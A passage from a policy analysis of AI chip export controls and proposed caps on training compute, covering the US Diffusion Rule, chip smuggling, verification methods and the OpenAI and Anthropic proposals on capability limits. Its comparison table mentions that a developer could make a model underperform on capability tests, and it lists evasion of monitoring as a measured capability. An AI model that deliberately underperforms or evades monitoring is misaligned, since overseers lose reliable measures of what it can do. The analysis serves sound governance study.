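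The strictest controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, a threshold that Nvidia's older A100 just exceeds (312 × 16 = 4,992). They also cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The first version of the controls, from October 2022, also depended on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with chips for China that had slower links, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that criterion in October 2023.

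TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model generates text (inference). Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's TPP. But *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight controls, reports that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. A TPP limit therefore restricts training more reliably than it restricts the use of trained models.

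### Three tiers and a national allocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Companies based in 18 partner countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence for use in those countries if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for exports to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo.

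Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a slightly more exact TPP for the H100 and puts a country's allocation at 49,901 of the chips. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and refuse them after that. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its allocation doubled. Small orders did not count towards the allocation.

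| Allowance | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National allocation with security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

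The national allocation ignored population and demand, so India and Malta would each have received 50,000 chips. CSIS warns that the number would shrink as chips improved, to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, though the total computing power would stay the same. A country at its limit would still fall behind, because the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

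BIS wanted these countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", and an allocation of 50,000 H100s is generous for that purpose. A single cluster of that many chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 59 days. But several companies would have shared the allocation, and few of them could have assembled such a cluster.

### Conditions for data-centre operators

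Companies that wanted more chips could apply for one of two kinds of approval, and an approved operator's purchases did not count towards the national allocation, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains.

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could obtain a universal approval to build data centres almost anywhere. Approved companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

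Companies from the middle tier could obtain a separate national approval for each country in which they operated. Their allowance grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS set the allowance about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Like a rising schedule for the EU threshold, the allowance therefore depended on a forecast.

Both kinds of operator had to meet security requirements, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless an alarm system could bring a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to vet staff, cut certain ties to Chinese suppliers and report twice a year on how many chips they had and where the chips were. Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example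 by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers.

The conditions on operators also restricted some uses of the chips. An operator needed permission to train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations outside the United States and its 18 partners, or to rent out chips for such training to a company based outside those countries. It also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

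A related part of the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published models and any closed model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically as published models improved, whereas the EU needs an amendment to change its threshold.

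### Seventeen EU members outside the top tier

Ten EU members were among the 18 partners: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. All the other members except Cyprus fell in the middle tier. The position of Cyprus was unclear, because CSET had placed it in the arms-embargo group in 2023, but the law firm Perkins Coie left it off its list of countries in the bottom tier.

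The division conflicted with the EU's single market, in which companies are supposed to operate in any member state on equal terms. A German company could have bought 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Berlin without a licence, but a Polish company would have needed one for the same site. CSIS noted that Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, and suggested that the US government doubted that some allies could stop chips from being resold.

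On the day the rule came out, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and the trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, objected in a joint statement to its treatment of European buyers. They said that unrestricted sales to the EU were in America's economic and security interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They did not object to restricting chip exports to China.

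### The withdrawal and the rules of late 2026

BIS told its enforcement staff in May 2025 not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. On 26 August 2026, CustomsMobile, an online copy of American trade regulations, still contained the instructions for adding up the TPP of an order, so BIS seems to have stopped enforcing the rule without fully removing it.

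The Trump administration has since considered its own worldwide licensing. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a draft with a simplified process for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s, which have about the processing performance of 3,800 H100s. Larger buyers would have to commit to building infrastructure in the United States. The Commerce Department confirmed it was planning new rules but denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

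In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened controls on China in one respect. It stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly fixes the weakness that the H20 exposed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the rule's maximum at about 900,000 H200s, so the policy still rations chips, but the ration now applies to China itself.

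Few sales seem to have followed at first. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Nvidia's revenue forecast included nothing from data-centre computing in China.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors have brought at least five cases over alleged attempts to move Nvidia equipment into China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. The Commerce Department has also said it will require licences to ship advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for US-based companies.

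Chinese universities on the American trade blacklist obtained Nvidia chips, as Yang (2026) reported in November in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. American officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in May 2025 that chips were being diverted, but told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling does take place (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

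Nobody has established how many chips reached China this way. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) lists the number among the questions the hearing left open. Prosecutions reveal only the attempts officials detected, so they prove that smuggling happens but are a poor guide to its scale. Licensing can also fail without smuggling. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

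The national allocations were partly a response to this problem. If officials cannot track every chip, they can reduce the number of spare chips in countries where smugglers might buy them. But such a limit also affects every honest buyer there.

Chinese companies can also use chips abroad without owning them. CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That capacity could power several hundred thousand H100s if all of it were used for AI chips. Under the Commerce Department's unfinished cloud rule, officials would have learned about some large training runs on rented chips.

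### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The best evidence that export limits have restricted China's computing power is its shortage of good chips. Huawei's leading chip has about 60% of the H100's performance, and its planned equivalent of the H200 is not due until the end of 2027, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. The post cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. The Institute for Progress noted that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, which suggests that domestic chips fell far short of demand. Importing the permitted 900,000 H200s would let China add roughly three times as much computing power as it could from Huawei's output alone.

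Critics of export controls cite DeepSeek's success with little computation. Its V3 model is good evidence that the first controls, issued in 2022, had a large gap, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls and that BIS restricted only in October 2023. V3 is weaker evidence about the stricter controls that followed.

A second argument is that the controls helped Chinese chip makers by removing their main competitor. According to Mills, Chinese companies had 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Market share is weak evidence for this argument, because a law that stops Nvidia from selling raises its rivals' share even if they make no more chips than before. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, predicts that renewed American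 sales would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its efforts to make its own chips.

The same report estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce America's lead over China in computing power, leaving the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. Policymakers can learn little about the size of the effect from so wide a range.

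The controls have probably left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. It is much less certain that the controls delayed any particular ability, since R1 came out only four months after OpenAI previewed the model it matched. The shortage may matter more for serving millions of users, which takes many chips at once, than for training one good model.

### Hardware limits and safety

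An export limit determines who may hold chips, but it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an incident or fix a fault. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in London could have bought 100,000 H100s and trained a model without safeguards, while a careful laboratory in Lisbon might have had to wait for a licence. The conditions for approved operators went further, but they mainly concerned theft, foreign influence and where training took place.

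Export controls also depend on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale and detect resale through other countries. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the controls themselves don't enable officials to do either. Technical ways of checking chips are part of the debate about a legal ceiling on training.

BIS argued on safety grounds that if the most advanced models and largest clusters spread in stages, people would have time to understand each generation's risks and prepare safeguards before the next countries obtained it. The aim is reasonable, but the delay helps only if someone studies the models in the meantime. The federal reporting order that might have supplied information for that work was revoked a week after BIS issued the rule.

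The delay would also have been short for models that need little computation. The 1,700 H100s that a buyer in the middle tier could obtain each year without a licence could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 66 days. At 40% of peak speed, they would have performed 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in less than six months.

### The EU as a buyer of computing power

The EU has ASML, which makes lithography machines, but it buys its most advanced AI chips from American designers. The United States can limit exports to keep computing power at home. If the EU limited purchases, European companies could do less and their competitors would have more chips available.

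By contrast, the European Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, a goal it set in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. It also plans up to five "gigafactories", publicly supported computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, twice the Diffusion Rule's allocation for a whole country. Even with H100s, one gigafactory could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

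A compute cap near that level would forbid a use that the EU is helping to pay for. It would also go against the wishes of France and Germany, which want even the present threshold raised. Unless other countries adopted the same cap, American and Chinese developers could still train larger models at home. The EU could keep those models off its market, but European companies would then lose access to them.

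These reasons make a European cap politically unlikely in the near future, but they apply less strongly to a very high one. Europe could build more data centres and still cap single training runs, because most customers want to run models or train smaller ones. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's largest estimate for a Mistral model was 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a cap of 10^27 would have let the company use almost fifty times as many in a training run. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier development in September 2026, which suggests that some European leaders might accept such a limit if the United States and China did too.

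## Proposals for a legal ceiling on training compute

None of the laws described so far caps training compute. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published an unusually detailed proposal for a cap. Their draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. A year later OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models may become, measured by how well they predict text. Anthropic replied that this measure is not enough by itself.

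### A ban above 10^24 operations

The draft forms part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The restrictions would last until researchers can build such systems safely, possibly for decades. The main limits are:

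- a ban on training any new model with more than 10^24 operations;
- a ban on further training of existing models with more than 10^23 operations;
- advance reporting and approval of any training run above 10^22 operations;
- registration and monitoring of any computing cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the coalition's technical body would receive all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. By Heim and Koessler's rough estimate, renting chips for 10^22 operations costs about $7,000, so the approval requirement would apply to many university projects.

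The cluster limit is meant to stop people from reaching the ceiling in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions, these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models.

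Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many can be downloaded, so officials could not take them back, but they could try to prevent anyone from changing them much. The limit of 10^23 operations may be too high to prevent major changes. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which greatly improved the model's mathematics, may well have taken fewer operations than that. The ban would not have covered such a run, though inspectors would have had to approve it.

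### Other caps and licences

The idea is older than this draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop training runs above a critical amount of compute. Governments could enforce it by controlling who gets chips, or by requiring hardware that prevents large clusters from being used beyond a set limit without authorisation.

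The licensing rule most comparable to Scher and colleagues' draft is the American Diffusion Rule, which required permission to train some closed models abroad with more than 10^26 operations. The draft requires approval starting at one ten-thousandth of that amount, wherever the training takes place. The American rule was meant to keep the most advanced training in trusted countries, so it needed a threshold near the frontier. The draft needs a threshold well below the frontier because it is meant to stop any further advance.

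### The argument for limiting the main input

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they propose limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. If training produces a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments then have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. They therefore argue that it is safer to cap compute, the main input to training, well below the amount that might produce such a model.

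The premise about prediction is largely right. Developers can forecast some test scores, but specific abilities, including dangerous ones, are harder to predict. The argument also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the harm could be reversed, governments could let companies train models, test them and correct mistakes, as the EU does.

As evidence of the size of the risk, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but their opinions do not measure the risk. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer testing to a ban.

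The argument also doesn't determine where the ceiling should be. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and chose 10^24 because they did not expect models trained at that scale with 2025 methods to be dangerous. Even if they are right, that is no reason to think 10^25 is unsafe. Developers have already trained models far above both figures, and no catastrophe of this kind has followed. Proponents answer that nobody would know how close the next model was to causing one, so a ceiling has to leave a wide margin.

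### Algorithms that lower the safe limit

A fixed ceiling allows more capable models each year, because developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the ceiling would have to fall at the same rate:

ceiling after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, and after four years about 1.2 × 10^22, which sixteen H100s could perform in nine days. Officials would therefore have to monitor much smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, which equals about two years of progress at the usual rate.

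Proponents reply that the law should restrict research too. The draft would ban or control work on more efficient training of general models, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the ceiling effective. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview and keep track of.

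This reply has become weaker since Scher and colleagues wrote it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Officials cannot interview those systems, and a small team with many AI agents might do research that once took a large staff. The draft also allows existing models to keep running, based on a judgement in August 2025 that they could not substantially speed up AI research. If they now can, then by Scher and colleagues' own reasoning inference must be controlled as well, which they describe as more invasive.

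### Lawful uses and countries that stay out

Most computing has nothing to do with superintelligence, so the draft would let companies run existing models and let the technical body approve larger training runs for self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests. Weather forecasting and other ordinary scientific computing could continue, although clusters capable of AI work would need monitoring. These exceptions would preserve many of today's uses but not the benefits of better general models. Scher and colleagues accept that loss as a drawback of the agreement, and also accept that inspections might leak trade secrets and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers.

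A country that stayed out of an agreement could overtake those that joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Under their draft agreement, countries would therefore have to join to get chips and chip-making equipment. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

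Denying chips is the more credible half of this reply, because so few companies make the advanced ones. Military threats are much less credible against a nuclear power, and a strike on a data centre wrongly suspected of exceeding the limit could start a war. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with modest steps such as hotlines between officials and advance notice of large training runs.

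### Checking a declared training run

A cap works only if officials can tell whether developers obey it. The easier task is to check a run that a developer has declared. Suppose a company reports training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 1,000 H100s for 26 days at 40% of their peak speed. The two standard estimates are

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

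1,000 × (26 × 86,400 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The two estimates agree, and the run is just below the ceiling. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the estimates as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. They also suggest making a third estimate from the electricity the run used. A company trying to hide a violation would then have to falsify that figure so that it matched the other two.

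All three estimates may still rely on the developer's own figures. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider's billing records would show how many it had, how they were connected and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on training compute, because the developer may have used some of the time for other work. The check is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. It is also hard for the EU to carry out alone, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

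Precise measurement of compute matters more for a cap than for a threshold. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a company that performed 1.8 × 10^24 operations and declared half of them could blame ordinary error. Such an error might delay the systemic-risk duties for one model under the AI Act, but under a cap it would let a prohibited run go ahead. This is one reason Scher and colleagues ask for much more than the EU does, including copies of the model during training and the power to rerun parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.

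### Finding an undeclared one

A developer that declares nothing still needs chips, so inspectors would search for clusters. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters and set deadlines that roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the compute ceiling.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding all clusters above this size |
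|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | First day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year |

A site with 10,000 chips is hard to hide. Satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and heat, and intelligence agencies probably know of most such sites already. To find smaller clusters, officials would compare chip makers' sales records with what owners declared, interview technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. Clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are very difficult to find.

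Smuggled chips are the most serious gap, because the sales records for them are false or missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If a secret project obtained 1,000 of these chips, or 1% of the lower figure, it could reach the ceiling in 12 days.

Finding a cluster also doesn't prove that anyone is training a model on it. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything. No published study has measured how often someone relying on power readings alone would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

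Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, since even a secret project needs engineers, suppliers and maintenance staff. The draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any confidentiality agreement that silenced them, and offer them and their families asylum. A tip could lead to a "challenge inspection", which would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the coalition's governing council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block inspections of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries continue their own intelligence work and giving them all the information the coalition collects.

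### Building the limit into chips

If chips could count their own operations, inspectors would depend less on records and informers. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that can do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari considers them adequate for cooperative companies but weak against anyone determined to cheat.

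Researchers have proposed two stronger designs. One spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which can disable part of the chip's essential logic when a licensed allowance of computation runs out. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to check everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

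| Method | State of development in Ansari's assessment |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Usable now, but only for rented chips |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for finding large sites, not for identifying AI training |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term; providers would need to share information |
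| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Among the least mature |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that began now would therefore help little before about mid-2032. Scher and colleagues think that once such devices were developed, owners could add them to existing chips within one to two years, if officials already knew where the chips were.

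Until then, the draft relies on cameras, resident inspectors and slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent training but still allow finished models to run by limiting the speed of those links. This method is already becoming somewhat less effective, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into having the model write answers, which slow cables are meant to allow.

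### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on how far the abilities of superintelligence may exceed those of people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

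The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It comes from the same prediction loss that appears in scaling laws:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives a probability of one in four to the token that comes next, its perplexity is 4. A model that always gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

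OpenAI's proposal is far less complete than Scher and colleagues' draft. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did not specify a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty. It did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer pre-train an equally good model with a third of the operations, a compute cap does not account for the gain. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* preferred perplexity for this reason.

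### Anthropic's reply of 4 December

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss figure by setting up training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

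The figures support the first point well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower (137 against 149). Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% of their speed. If this holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, because companies would respond to the limit by putting more effort into improvements it didn't cover.

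Anthropic would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. Capability tests come closest to measuring what a limit is meant to control, but under a cap, companies that now want high scores would want scores low enough to keep developing.

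| Measure | When a developer knows the figure | How an outsider could check it | How a developer could get round a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Chip records, electricity use and inspections | Use better algorithms, distillation or more inference compute |
| Perplexity | As a forecast before training; exactly after pre-training | Run the pre-trained model on an agreed text | Change the training data or test format, or rely on reinforcement learning |
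| Capability tests | After training | Run the finished model on agreed tests | Make the model underperform, or withhold tools and thinking time |

Of compute, perplexity and capability, compute is the easiest to measure from outside and the only one that can reveal an undeclared training run. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but each company now uses its own code and test text, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves. A common test would make the figures comparable, but only for models that companies hand over. An agreement based on perplexity or capability would still need much of the chip tracking in Scher and colleagues' draft to find models that companies keep secret.
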